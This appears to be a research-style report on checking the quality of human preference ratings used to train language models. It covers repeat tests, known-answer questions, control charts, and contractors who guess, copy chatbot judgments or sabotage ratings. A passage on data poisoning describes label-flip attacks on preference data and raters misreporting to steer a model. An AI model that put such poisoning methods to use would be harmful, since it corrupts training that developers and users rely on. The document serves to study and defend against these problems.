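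A few design choices make the test harder to pass by accident. If the responses swap sides on the second showing, as in the pilot, the self-agreement of a rater who always clicks the left one falls from 100% to zero. There should be enough time between the two showings for the rater to forget the first answer. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), in which eight people judged how similar pairs of responses were, used both a delay and a reversed order. It also included pairs of identical responses, which anyone paying attention should rate as similar. In a preference task, identical pairs should get a tie. If the interface allows no ties, the rater's choices on these pairs directly measure whether they favor one side.

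The figure of 107 depends heavily on δ, which Liu, Wang and colleagues assumed rather than measured. It can be estimated from *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), in which ten people compared answers to their own past ChatGPT queries, then judged 75 of the same pairs again three days later. They preferred the same response 68% of the time. This rose to 73.9% when they had first called one response "much better" and fell to 58.6% when they had called it "slightly better". If all ten were careful throughout, 68% implies a δ of 0.64, and the repeat test would need about 1,900 items instead of 107. This estimate is rough because the sample was small and raters could also answer "about the same", so some of the mismatches were changes from a preference to a tie. Still, 0.64 is far above the assumed 0.1. Repeating only items on which the rater first expressed a strong preference would roughly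 halve the 1,900.

The repeat test alone can't determine δ, because self-agreement depends only on the product η(1 − δ). A rater who guesses on a fifth of items and is otherwise fairly consistent (δ = 0.1) matches their earlier answers 86% of the time, as does a rater who never guesses but is less sure of their preferences (δ = 0.28). A company therefore has to estimate δ separately, for instance by having researchers rate the same kinds of items twice under good conditions.

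The estimate of 107 items may be too high, because the formula assumes that a rater who was careful with an item the first time is careful with it again. If carelessness is instead independent each time an item is shown, η in the formula becomes η². The rater with η = 0.8 then matches their earlier answers 79% of the time rather than 86%, and about 40 items are enough.

*Aligning Intraobserver Agreement by Transitivity* (2020) proposes a way to test consistency without repeating any comparison. If a rater prefers A to B and B to C, they should also prefer A to C. The rater can't rely on remembering an earlier answer, because all three comparisons are different. But a rater who answers at random will contradict themselves in only a quarter of these sets of three, compared with half of repeated comparisons. The proposal is theoretical, and a rater who always chose the longer option would pass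 this test too.

Outsiders can rarely run any of these tests on published data. According to *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026), the more widely used RLHF datasets lack repeated items.

### Known-answer questions

Most comparisons have no right answer, so the developer first has to find some that do. In *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025) propose using an existing reward model to estimate the probability that people would prefer response A, then picking the pairs for which this probability is furthest from one half. They tested a Skywork reward model on six preference datasets. In most of the datasets, more than 90% of the most certain tenth of its predictions matched the recorded preference. Two other reward models produced a similar pattern.

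An answer can match and still be wrong, because the reward model and the people who made the dataset may share a bias. If the model's confidence is highest when one response is much longer, the questions will mainly test whether raters prefer long responses. Liu, Cai and colleagues suggest that experts filter the candidates. The experts should make sure the better response is the shorter or plainer one in a good number of the questions, so that raters can't pass by following a simple rule.

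An easier option is the instructed check, which tells the rater which answer to select. Survey researchers have long used these to find people who aren't reading. Liu, Cai and colleagues compared the two kinds of check in a trial with 90 people on Prolific, a site for recruiting paid study participants. Each person chose the safer response in nine pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF. The same two pairs served as checks for everyone, but for 45 of the participants the prompt in those pairs ended with a sentence such as "This is an attention check question" and named the response to select. Passing both checks earned a bonus worth half the base payment. The other seven pairs also had fairly clear answers, so the team could measure everyone's accuracy on them.

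| Type of check | Accuracy of those who passed | Accuracy of those who failed | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Disguised known-answer questions | 92.2% | 81.1% | 11.1 points |
| Instructed checks | 90.3% | 83.3% | 7.0 points |

Disguised known-answer questions separated good raters from bad ones better than instructed checks did. A rater who skims can spot an instruction, obey it and go back to guessing, while a good rater who concentrates on the two responses can miss an instruction at the end of the prompt and fail. Both may have narrowed the gap in pass rates between good and bad raters on the instructed checks. An instructed check also tests only whether someone reads, while a known-answer question tests whether they can tell which response is safer, the skill they need for the other seven pairs. The disguised questions could therefore have predicted accuracy better even if all raters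 had been equally attentive.

With 45 people per group and seven pairs each, the 4.1-point difference between the two gaps has a margin of error of more than 10 points. The direction makes sense, but a trial this small could easily have produced the difference by chance.

Two questions are also too few to judge a rater by. Someone who guesses passes both a quarter of the time, and a good rater who gets 92% of such questions right fails at least one 15% of the time.

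### How raters learn to spot them

Known-answer questions work only if raters treat them like any other item. Raters who recognize them can save their effort for those questions, so a high score is no longer evidence of careful work elsewhere. Both *A Survey on Task Assignment in Crowdsourcing* (2021) and *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help* (2021) warn that workers can identify the questions together. Repetition is the easiest clue. If 200 raters each answer 50 questions a week from a pool of 100, every question appears about 100 times a week, and by the second week each rater has already seen about half of the questions they get. A few raters comparing notes in a chat group could list the whole pool in days.

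Liu, Cai and colleagues recommend between a few tens of check questions and a hundred. That may be enough for a short project, but showing a rater 50 a week for six months without repeats takes 1,300. A reward model makes this feasible. Selecting the tenth of 13,000 ordinary pairs on which the model is most certain gives 1,300 candidates, which experts then filter.

Raters can also spot a test question when it is much easier than its neighbors, when its responses read like an older model's, or when it covers an unfamiliar subject in the middle of a batch. The developer can avoid most of this by drawing test questions from the same prompts and models as the current work and replacing them whenever the models change. It also helps to include some questions that are only moderately easy, but careful raters will miss more of these, so the developer has to lower the expected score.

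### Speed and answer patterns

The interface can record how long a rater spends on each item and which side they choose. These records take almost no effort to collect and cover all of a rater's work, so even a weak signal shows up quickly. If the order of responses is random, a careful rater should choose the left one about half the time. A rater who clicks left without reading on a fifth of items will choose it 60% of the time. By the same formula as before, about 265 ordinary items are enough to tell the two raters apart. This check won't detect a rater who guesses but varies the side.

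Raters can answer so quickly that they can't have read the text. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (de Langis, Walker and colleagues, 2025) used pairs from Anthropic's helpfulness data that averaged 356 words, including the prompt. To answer a pair of that length in ten seconds, a rater would have to read about 36 words a second. Time per word is a fairer measure than time per item, because a rater can judge a short pair properly in a few seconds.

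Once impossibly fast ratings are excluded, reading time is a much weaker sign of quality. In that experiment, 300 people on Prolific judged 1,000 pairs of responses, with three people per pair. The software blurred the text, and raters had to move the mouse over the words to read them. Raters who disagreed read slightly more slowly than those who agreed (338 milliseconds per word compared with 315), the opposite of what we would expect if haste were the main cause of disagreement. They also went back and forth between the two responses more often. Hard items probably slow people down and also make them disagree, so a company that rewarded slow reading would mostly be rewarding people for getting hard items.

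People who agreed had read about the same share of the words as those who didn't (58% and 57%). Many stopped before the end of a response, especially the one they went on to reject. This is often a sensible way to save time, but raters who do it will miss a false claim in the last sentence. De Langis and colleagues suggest asking comprehension questions about the later parts of responses. A known-answer question with its decisive error in the final sentence would also test whether raters read to the end, without revealing that it is a test.

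These raters were probably more careful than most. They had approval ratings of at least 95% on the platform, and they read less than a tenth of the words in only 1.9% of cases. Uncovering text with a mouse slows reading, so the reading times don't apply to an ordinary interface.

### Bonuses

A company that can measure how careful its raters are can reward them for it, either with an all-or-nothing bonus for passing enough checks or with proportional pay for each check passed. With 50 known-answer questions a week and a maximum bonus of $100, a careful rater who gets 92% right would average $92 a week under proportional pay, while one who guesses on a fifth of items would average about $84. If the company instead pays $100 only for at least 42 right answers, the careful rater gets the bonus in 98% of weeks and the rater who sometimes guesses gets it in about 56%.

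Raters respond to the scheme they are under, so the all-or-nothing scheme's large apparent advantage in this example may not hold. Liu, Wang and colleagues analyze what happens when each rater weighs pay against effort and chooses η accordingly. They measure how far the company's result falls short of what it could achieve if it observed η directly. With n checks, this shortfall shrinks in proportion to 1/√(n log n) under the best all-or-nothing scheme and 1/n under the best proportional one. To cut the shortfall at 100 checks to a tenth, the company would need a total of about 5,400 checks with all-or-nothing pay and about 1,000 with proportional pay.

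Raters dislike uncertain pay, and the company has to compensate them for it. Proportional pay averages over all the checks, so luck matters less as their number grows. More checks also make the outcome of an all-or-nothing scheme more predictable, but the rater can then ease off until their expected score is only just above the threshold. Some risk of missing the bonus therefore always remains, and it shrinks slowly as checks are added. Liu, Cai and colleagues prove the same slow rate for a wider class of tests, including ones that grade written answers on a scale.

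This advantage depends on raters being averse to risk. If they cared only about their average pay, a well-chosen proportional scheme would reach the ideal with any number of checks. The rates also describe only what happens as n grows large, so they can't be used to tell which scheme is better at, say, 20 checks. The comparison is based on theory and simulation, and the Prolific trial used only an all-or-nothing bonus.

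Liu, Cai and colleagues note that proportional pay doesn't guarantee a chosen level of effort, whereas a threshold lets the company hold raters close to it. A company could combine the two by paying a modest proportional bonus and enforcing a minimum standard separately.

### A weekly control chart

Factories use control charts to decide when a measurement has strayed further than chance would explain. The same method works for raters. Suppose each rater answers 50 known-answer questions a week, mixed into about 1,000 ordinary items, and sound raters get 92% right. The standard deviation of a weekly score is

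√(0.92 × 0.08 / 50) = 3.8 percentage points

An alarm set two standard deviations below the expected score goes off when a rater scores below about 84%. By the normal approximation, 2.3% of sound raters, or roughly five out of 200, will score below that in any week through bad luck. The exact number depends on how the company rounds the cutoff. An alarm at 41 or fewer right answers gives about three false alarms a week, and one at 42 or fewer gives about nine.

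The chart is good at finding serious carelessness. With the alarm at 41, it has about a 97% chance of catching, in a single week, a rater who guesses on half of all items. A rater who guesses on a fifth of items has an expected score of 83.6%, very close to the alarm threshold, and triggers the alarm in only 44% of weeks.

Combining several weeks of scores helps detect these milder cases. Over four weeks and 200 questions, the standard deviation falls to 1.9 points and the alarm line rises to about 88%. The chart then has about a 96% chance of detecting the rater who guesses on a fifth of the questions, with about as many false alarms as before. For example, a rater who scores 46, 44, 43 and 43 out of 50 never triggers the weekly alarm, but the total of 176 out of 200 is just low enough to trigger the four-week one.

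The company should also plot the average of all raters. With 200 raters, chance moves that average by only about 0.3 points from week to week, so a drop of one point means something has changed for everyone. A batch of harder questions, a revised guideline or a new time limit is a much more likely cause than 200 people losing interest in the same week. Because the average also depends on how hard the questions are, the company has to calculate the 92% from the questions now in use and recalculate it whenever the pool changes.

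### After an alarm

Suppose 10 raters who guess on a fifth of items work alongside the 200 sound ones. In a typical week, the alarm at 41 flags about four of the 10 and three of the 200. Nearly half of the flagged raters have done nothing wrong, so the first step is to review their work.

The reviewer should start with the questions the rater missed. Errors scattered across subjects, with several answers given in a few seconds, suggest guessing, while errors that all involve refusals suggest that the rater has misread a rule. The answer key may also be wrong, and a question that many good raters miss should be removed from the pool. Asking the rater also helps, because they may know about an unreported interface problem or time limit.

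If the problem is real, the next step is to retrain the rater. Known-answer questions are useful here too, but this time the rater is told that they are a test and is shown the right answer afterwards. In experiments on labeling objects in images, *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help* found that testing people this way both at the start and regularly afterwards maintained quality much better than doing either alone. Warnings and bonuses tied to the results improved quality further. These questions must come from a separate pool, because a question can't be used as a hidden test once raters have been shown its answer.

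A rater's score may rise the week after retraining even if the retraining had no effect, because a sound rater who had one unlucky week will usually return to about 92% without help. A second alarm on fresh questions is far more informative, because a sound rater has only about a 0.03% chance of triggering two in a row.

The company then has to decide what to do with the ratings collected since the rater's last good week. A second person can rate a random 100 of those items to show how bad the original ratings are. The ratings are usually still worth keeping if the rater guessed on a fifth of items, but if the rater guessed on everything, they are useless and someone else should redo them. If the rater misread one rule, only the items that rule affects need to be rated again.

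Removing a rater is the last resort, after retraining has failed to stop the alarms and a person has read the rater's work. A company with a permanent workforce that dismissed people at their first weekly alarm would lose more than half of its 200 sound raters within a year. A single study can reasonably discard suspect data straight away. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* dropped 151 of its 972 main judgments because of incomplete pairs, failed attention checks or other abnormal behavior.

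## Raters who guess, use AI or choose badly on purpose

Routine monitoring mostly finds raters who have become careless or have misunderstood a rule. Other raters knowingly break the rules by guessing to save time, letting a chatbot do the rating, or choosing the worse response on purpose. In September 2026 the news site 404 Media reported all three among people paid to train commercial models.

### OpenAI's contractors

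The contractors on OpenAI's Project Lily rate ChatGPT's replies to real users. According to the documents Cox obtained, a good reply is accurate, helpful and "appropriately warm". Contractors also check that ChatGPT doesn't flatter the user or present itself as a person. These judgments have no answer key, and a rater who asks a chatbot whether a reply is too flattering may be relying on a system with the same fault. According to one internal document, more than ten thousand contractors work on some OpenAI projects.

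Three contractors spoke to Cox anonymously, and two of them said people had lost their jobs for using AI. One said that "in a group of thousands there are tons that have been caught". Another admitted using AI and shared what they said was a termination letter, which cited problems with the "authenticity" of their work. Nobody gave a count, so these accounts don't show how common the practice is. OpenAI declined to comment.

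The evidence includes on-the-record statements as well as anonymous accounts. Mercor, a company that employed two of the three, said that its contracts prohibit using language models to complete projects and that it immediately removes anyone it confirms has done so. According to Futurism, a Mercor spokeswoman told the Wall Street Journal that the company had caught some contractors using AI to rate AI outputs. Low pay may not be the whole explanation, since International Business Times' *OpenAI Contractors Fired for Using AI on ChatGPT Training Work* (2026) reports that some assignments paid more than $50 an hour.

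OpenAI's projects also have reviewers who check other contractors' work for signs of AI use, such as repetitive words, heavy use of the em dash and very fast work. Their instructions tell them to "judge the overall pattern, not one clue", and not to tell contractors why they suspect AI, because that would make it easier to hide. Reviewers may not use GPTZero or any other AI detector, which the instructions describe as unreliable, and may not use AI themselves, even for grammar or translation. Most of these signs appear only in written summaries and critiques. When a rater only chooses between two responses, there is no writing to check, and a rater who copied the choice from a chatbot can avoid looking too fast by waiting a minute before clicking.

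A fourth anonymous contractor, who had worked on models for various companies, said they either chose outputs at random or deliberately picked the worst one. They doubted that this made much difference, since hundreds of other people were also rating. The contractor's own statement is the only evidence for this account.

### Earlier cases

The best-known early estimate of AI use by crowd workers comes from *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West, June 2023). The researchers paid 44 MTurk workers $1 per summary to condense medical abstracts, and recorded their keystrokes. They trained a classifier on summaries that people wrote before ChatGPT existed and on 320 that ChatGPT wrote. It labeled 21 of the 46 new summaries (46%) as AI-written, or 15 (33%) at a 98% probability threshold. It labeled all five summaries that workers typed without pasting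 anything as human-written. GPTZero did much worse than this classifier, recognizing only six of ten summaries that the researchers generated with ChatGPT.

A month later, *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work* (Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro et al., 2023) reported a similar rate of AI use among 168 workers on Prolific, and a test of ways to prevent it with 720 more. An estimated 27.6% used AI when nothing discouraged it. The figure fell to about 16% when the instructions directly asked workers not to use AI and the page made copying difficult. Only 11 of the 31 workers with near-certain signs of AI use admitted to it.

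These figures are old, and they can't be applied to ratings because writing a summary takes much more work than choosing between two. More recently, *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms* (Zhang, Walatka and colleagues, 2026) tested for AI agents that complete whole surveys. The share of respondents who failed at least one of five tests ranged from 6% on Prolific to 41% on MTurk (through a recruiting service), compared with 2.4% of 211 people who took the survey in person. The tests may miss people who use AI for only part of their answers, and such partial use is probably more common among raters.

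Contractors at Scale AI were also submitting AI-written work in 2023. Landymore's *The AI Company Zuckerberg Just Poured $14 Billion Into* summarizes a 2025 investigation by the magazine Inc. into a program that trained Google's AI. The contributors were supposed to be experts in their fields, but internal documents covering March 2023 to April 2024 describe gibberish, false information and "GPT-generated thought processes". Former workers told Inc. that many spammers still got paid, that nobody verified degrees, and that some people the company had removed came back using a VPN.

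Scale AI's supervisors were told the opposite of what OpenAI's reviewers were told, and used an AI detector called ZeroGPT. Some memos also called for excluding contributors from whole countries, including Kenya and Pakistan, which shuts out honest workers there and does little to stop anyone with a VPN. A Scale AI spokesperson said the story was full of inaccuracies and that the company had safeguards to remove spam "before anything goes to customers". The documents show that spam entered the program, but not how much of it reached Google.

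### Guessing, sabotage and copied judgments

If guesses replace 5% of ratings that were all correct, the flip rate rises by 2.5 percentage points. If a saboteur reverses those ratings instead, it rises by 5 points. The increases are smaller when the original ratings already contain errors. They would be 1.7 and 3.4 points if the flip rate started at the 16% estimated for InstructGPT.

Guessed ratings add no information, while deliberately bad ones also cancel out a careful rater's. The table shows how much extra data is needed to make up for each kind, calculated with the formula for random flips.

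| What replaces 5% of correct ratings | Rise in flip rate | Extra comparisons needed | Recorded share for the more polished of two equally good answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Guesses | 2.5 points | 11% | 50% |
| Reversed choices | 5 points | 23% | 50% |
| Choices by an AI that picks the polished answer 90% of the time | Depends on the items | No number removes the bias | 52% |

The anonymous saboteur's doubts were therefore reasonable. If one rater in 300 reversed every choice, the amount of data needed would rise by just over 1%. On a specialist subject with only ten raters, one saboteur would raise it by 56%.

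Copied AI judgments do a different kind of damage, because they bias the data in the same direction every time. The flip rate could fall, since the AI may well be more accurate than a hurried person on factual questions, but the bias would remain. With a penalty of τ = 0.1, if 52% of recorded ratings prefer the polished answer, the optimal policy favors it by 2.2 to 1. If 30% of the ratings came from the AI, roughly the share in the 2023 summary studies, the recorded preference would be 62% and the odds more than 100 to 1.

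Ratings made with AI also look good. In the Prolific experiments, summaries classified as AI-written kept 40% of the essential keywords, compared with 31% for human ones, but were much more alike. A rater who always chooses the worse answer on purpose is much easier to catch, because they would fail nearly all the known-answer questions. The company could also recover the information by reversing their answers. Someone who mixes honest choices, guesses and deliberately bad choices is harder to distinguish from a poor rater.

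A saboteur with a goal could do more harm than the formula implies. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that raters may misreport their preferences to pull the model towards their own views. In data poisoning, an attacker deliberately corrupts training data. According to *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026), recent attacks select a small subset of comparisons to flip, unlike random errors, which can affect any comparison. Assigning items at random and having several people rate each one makes it harder for a single rater to target a topic.

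### How to find copied judgments

The agreement rate becomes misleading when several raters copy the same AI. Suppose the AI's choice differs from the majority view of careful people on 20% of pairs, and each careful rater follows the majority 85% of the time. Two careful raters agree on 74.5% of pairs. A careful rater and one who copies the AI agree on 71%, but two copiers agree on every pair. Once copiers make up more than about 11% of raters, they agree with their colleagues more often than careful raters do.

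*Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* (Zhang, Pang and colleagues, 2025) proposes a score that allows for this. The company has an AI judge the same pairs, then groups them by the AI's answer. Within each group, it measures how often two raters' answers match on the same pair and subtracts how often they match on different pairs.

When the AI has chosen response A, a rater who copies the AI also chooses A. The copier therefore matches a careful rater 71% of the time, whether or not they are judging the same pair, and gets a score of 0. Two careful raters get a score of about 0.16, because they match 74.5% of the time on the same pair but only 59% on different pairs. Their match rate is higher on the same pair because they tend to reject the AI's choice on the same pairs.

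The researchers tested the method on 10,461 real comparisons after replacing some of the raters with simulated cheaters, who copied GPT-4, guessed or mostly gave the most common answer. A randomly chosen original rater outscored a randomly chosen cheater about 85% of the time, compared with 65% when the score was simple agreement. In the worst tenth of trials, the figure for simple agreement was 40% or less, which is worse than chance.

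Some of the original raters still scored below the average cheater, perhaps because they had harder items or had cheated themselves. The method also works best when the company uses the same AI as the copiers, and the tests used models that are now old. If a newer model differed from the majority of careful people on only 5% of pairs, the careful raters' score in the example would fall from 0.16 to about 0.05. Copying from a better AI judge would thus be harder to detect, though it would also distort the ratings less.

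### False accusations

Even a good test for AI use flags many honest people when a company applies it to a large workforce. Suppose 500 of 10,000 contractors use AI, and a test catches two thirds of them but also flags 2.4% of honest workers, the same share as was flagged among people who took the 2026 survey in person. The test would flag about 333 AI users and 228 honest workers, so about four in ten of those flagged would be honest.

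Typing records did best in that survey. They flagged none of the 211 people tested in person, though a sample of that size can't rule out a false-positive rate of about 1%. Pasting alone is weak evidence of AI use. On MTurk in 2023, workers pasted text into 26 of the summaries that the classifier judged human under its stricter setting, often because they were rearranging sentences from the abstract. In a pilot in *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research*, 45% of Prolific participants tried to copy or paste on a page with an open question. *A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026) looked for narrower patterns, such as copying the survey's text and also pasting text from elsewhere. It flagged 8% in its baseline survey, but warns that even these rules can misclassify human answers.

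Many researchers rely on writing style to spot AI-generated answers. In *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026), 44 of 100 researchers who had collected written answers from crowd workers reported seeing AI-generated ones. They most often mentioned an AI-like style as the sign. Seventeen of the 44 had rejected submissions, and 17 had blocked workers.

OpenAI's rule against explaining suspicions makes it hard for innocent contractors to defend themselves, but it also helps keep cheaters from learning how to avoid detection. In the 2026 survey, the tests caught every AI agent whose designers didn't know what the tests were, but never caught an agent whose designers had full knowledge of them. Each run of that agent cost $6.23, though the survey paid only $1. A company can keep the signs it looks for secret and still treat contractors fairly by telling them which items are in question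 and having a second reviewer, who hasn't seen the accusation, examine the work.

An interview is a better basis for dismissing a rater suspected of using AI than their punctuation is. The reviewer can ask the rater to explain a few recent choices, though an honest rater may not remember items from last week. Having the rater judge new pairs on a video call avoids this problem. If a rater agrees with a particular AI on 95% of pairs when alone but on only 75% when supervised, about 30 supervised pairs are enough to tell the two rates apart. The drop shows that the rater works differently when watched, which could mean that they use AI when alone or that they are usually careless.

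### The cost of surveillance

Supervising a few flagged raters for an hour is much less intrusive than recording everyone all day. Mercor requires its contractors to install time-tracking software. In April 2026 the company confirmed a security breach (Nolan, 2026, *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*). At least seven class actions followed, according to PYMNTS's *AI Startup Mercor Faces Lawsuit Over Data Breach*. Plaintiffs allege that the breach exposed interview recordings, facial biometric data and screenshots of workers' computers. *Mercor Data Breach*, by Hausfeld, a law firm that represents some of the plaintiffs, attributes the screenshots to monitoring software called Insightful. The Jerusalem Post reports that Mercor denied wrongdoing.

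Records of which workers are suspected of cheating can also leak. *Scale AI Leaks Meta, Google, xAI Confidential Files* (Ticong, 2025) describes openly accessible documents that labeled some workers as "cheating" and listed others as "mistakenly banned". On projects like Lily, screenshots can also capture the private conversations that contractors are rating. The interface can instead record only keystrokes, pasting and time within the task, and the company can delete these records once it has checked the batch.

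### Permitted AI help

A ban reduces AI use but doesn't end it, and it has drawbacks. Among the summaries classified as human in the Prolific experiment, those by workers directly asked not to use AI kept fewer of the essential keywords. Strict rules may also make people less willing to admit using AI. Veselovsky and colleagues caution against treating all AI use as cheating, since some tasks may benefit from it.

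AI can influence raters even when they use it openly. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) reports an experiment with 410 annotators. Seeing an AI's suggested labels didn't make them faster, but it made them more confident and moved their answers towards the AI's. When the researchers used the resulting labels to evaluate models, one score on a scale from 0 to 1 rose by as much as 0.56. A company that checks its model against such labels is partly measuring how well the model agrees with an AI.

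A company that permits AI help can measure the AI's influence on ratings. It can ask for the rater's own choice first, then show the AI's evidence and record whether the choice changes. If raters switch to the more polished answer far more often than to the plainer one, the company can limit the tool to checking facts, or keep the affected ratings out of its evaluations. When raters hide their AI use, the company doesn't know which ratings to compare. A tool built into the interface also gives raters less reason to paste users' private messages into an outside chatbot.

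Whether to ban raters from using AI depends on what they are judging. A ban makes sense for Project Lily's questions about warmth and flattery, where the developer wants a person's reaction. On a coding task, a ban could stop a rater from discovering that the better-looking program doesn't run.

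## Telling carelessness from disagreement and from having no opinion

Raters who follow every rule can still disagree, so the right remedy for differing ratings depends on why they differ. In PRISM, a model answered "yes" to the question "Does God exist?", and three people scored that answer 71, 17 and 17 out of 100. They probably hold different beliefs, so retraining them would only hide a real disagreement. Also in PRISM, one person scored the same greeting 10, 50 and 100. That person may have clicked without reading, or may have no opinion about greetings, in which case a reward model has nothing to learn from the scores.

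### Four kinds of answer

In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that developers should find out whether a rating expresses a preference at all before deciding how to combine it with others. The idea comes from survey research. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse reported that many people who answered the same political question months apart gave almost random answers. Survey researchers call these non-attitudes. People without an opinion answer anyway, to be cooperative or to avoid seeming ignorant. Other experiments found that people often form a preference only when asked, so the wording affects their answer. For example, they choose differently when they read about a 90% survival rate than a 10% death rate.

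| Category | What the rating reflects | Test | Treatment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Non-attitude | No opinion; the rater answers because the task requires it | Repeat the item: the answer swings widely on content that gives little reason for a preference | Leave the rating out or give it little weight |
| Constructed preference | A judgment made on the spot from whatever stands out | Reword the item without changing its meaning: the answer changes | Improve the question and interpret the rating cautiously |
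| Measurement artifact | A fault in the task or in how the rater did it | Look for illogical answers, such as a high score for a reply that only repeats the prompt | Fix the task or screen the raters |
| Genuine preference | What the rater values, even if the view is still forming | Repeat and reword: the answer mostly holds and fits the rater's other answers | Train on it, and represent both sides if raters differ |

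You can't tell from a single rating whether the rater was careless, disagreed or had no opinion. In the paper's notation, a rater's hidden preference between two responses is 1, 0 or ∅ (none), but the interface records only 1 or 0.

The developer has to ask raters for their reasons, or compare groups of raters, to discover that one rater takes "helpful" to mean informative and another takes it to mean comforting. Repeating and rewording questions won't reveal this difference.

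### Inconsistent scores in two datasets

Ghafouri and colleagues searched two public datasets for cases in which the same person gave different scores to similar items. In the first, *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024), 1,500 people born in 75 countries chatted with 21 language models and scored the replies on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The slider recorded a number from 1 to 100 but didn't show it. In the second, *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), 100 people each scored the same 150 prompts from 0 (benign) to 100 (extremely harmful).

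Software measured the similarity of the texts on a scale where 1 means identical. The researchers counted two scores as inconsistent if they were at least 15 points apart.

| | PRISM | PluriHarms |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Similarity required | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Pairs of scores compared | 683 | 673 |
| Inconsistent pairs | 136 (19.9%) | 240 (35.7%) |

Both percentages overstate how often raters contradicted themselves. In PRISM, only 65 of the 136 inconsistent pairs had identical replies. The replies in the other 71 differed, so a careful rater could have had a reason to score them differently. The paper also reports that the median PRISM rater was inconsistent on 56.4% of similar pairs. This figure probably includes many different replies to the same prompt, because an appendix check at the same cutoff covers 43,933 pairs instead of 683.

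The PluriHarms figure comes from only seven pairs of prompts, each scored by most of the 100 raters. Ghafouri and colleagues expected different scores for four of those pairs, because one prompt was worse than the other. About 106 of the 240 inconsistencies came from raters who scored the worse prompt more than 15 points higher, as expected.

The cleanest evidence comes from the three pairs that the researchers judged equivalent:

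| Subject of both prompts | Average scores | Raters whose scores differed by more than 30 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The education of Goldman Sachs executives | 6.2 and 6.2 | 5.0% |
| How to reverse-engineer an app to find its weaknesses | 48.2 and 49.3 | 22.2% |
| How to run a nuclear reactor unsafely | 79.6 and 64.7 | 24.2% |

One rater gave the two reactor prompts 100 and 0.

### The 44 classified cases

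In 44 of the PRISM cases, the prompt, the reply and the model were identical. Ghafouri and colleagues classified these cases by hand as 25 non-attitudes, 14 constructed preferences, 4 measurement artifacts and 1 genuine but unsettled preference. Their main example of a non-attitude is the greeting that received scores of 10, 50 and 100. An example of a constructed preference is a rater's scores of 87 and 54 for a neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model, since the reply could seem either balanced or evasive. The measurement artifacts included scores of 47 and 1 for a reply that only repeated the user's question.

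The researchers sorted cases partly by whether they could imagine anyone having a stable preference about the content. They could imagine none for greetings and thanks, so they classed all 18 such cases as non-attitudes. That result is therefore not independent evidence that people have no preferences about greetings. The researchers acknowledge that others might sort borderline cases differently. They also examined only inconsistent scores, so the 57% they classed as non-attitudes is not an estimate of the share among ratings in general.

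PRISM wasn't designed to retest people. After the first turn of a conversation, it showed two replies from the same model, which were sometimes identical. Some of the 44 cases may be scores given to identical replies shown side by side, rather than a change of mind over time. In four of the nine examples the paper prints, one score is exactly 50, which could mean the rater left the slider in the middle.

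Large swings also seem to be uncommon. Kirk and colleagues found 44 other cases in which one person scored identical replies, usually from closely related models. The scores differed by a median of 1 point and an average of 5.8. One participant scored the same greeting 97, 93 and 97. Seeing the replies together must have made it easier to score them alike, so these differences are a better measure of slider noise than of how stable opinions are.

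### How removing raters changed the harm judgments

The paper's most striking claim is that filtering out inconsistent raters flips the majority judgment of harm for 18.6% of the PluriHarms prompts. For this analysis, the researchers used a different measure of inconsistency:

inconsistency ratio = variance of a rater's scores within one topic / variance expected for random prompts scored by the same rater

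They split the raters at the median ratio, repeatedly drew five people from each half, and called a prompt harmful if most of the five scored it above 50. Compared with draws from all raters, draws from the more consistent half gave the opposite judgment on 17 prompts, and draws from the less consistent half did so on 11. The first count is 11% of the 150 prompts and the two counts together are 18.7%, so the published figure may combine them.

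A reliable rater can have a high ratio. Suppose two people score three prompts about locks, which ask how a lock works, how to open one without tools, and how to break into a house silently. One gives 70, 75 and 80, and the other gives 5, 45 and 90. If their scores vary equally across random prompts, the second person gets a much higher ratio because their scores separate a harmless question from a request for help with burglary. Li and colleagues generated the prompts on each subject to range from harmless to clearly harmful, so good raters should spread their scores.

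This could also explain why the half with lower ratios gave scores 13.2 points higher on average. Someone who treats a whole topic as dangerous will give it uniformly high scores. Ghafouri and colleagues interpret the gap as a sign that unstable raters are too permissive, but their measure can't distinguish carelessness from a closer reading as the cause. PluriHarms also contains many borderline prompts, for which a small change in the pool of raters can easily reverse the majority. The researchers leave open whether training a reward model on the filtered ratings would improve it, and nobody has tested this.

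### Inattention, noise or no preference

The simplest explanation for the swings is that raters weren't paying attention. Ghafouri and colleagues reply that inconsistencies persist among people who pass attention checks, but none of their main analyses separates raters that way. Their better argument is that the swings depend on content and wording, which the equivalent pairs support. A rater who set the slider at random twice would produce a gap of more than 30 points 49% of the time. On the Goldman Sachs pair, only 5% of raters had such a gap, so at most about 10% were scoring at random. If the same share did so on the other two pairs, random scoring would explain only about 5 of the 22 to 24 percentage points. But inattentive raters don't always score at random. A rater who skims might react to one alarming word and miss the rest of the request.

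Others would call the swings ordinary noise. Liu and colleagues describe the standard statistical view, in which each comparison is a noisy reading of a hidden reward. On that view, a rater who picks response A on three occasions out of four has a real but weak preference, and more ratings will measure it. Ghafouri and colleagues accept this for many constructed preferences. Their objection is that some errors lean one way. For this they rely on the link between inconsistency and permissiveness, which is weak evidence for the reasons above, but the reactor prompts make the point better. On the app prompts, individual swings almost canceled out, and the two averages differed by about 1 point. On the reactor prompts, one wording scored 15 points lower on average, and collecting more ratings would only confirm the gap. (Some raters may have thought the two requests really did differ in danger.)

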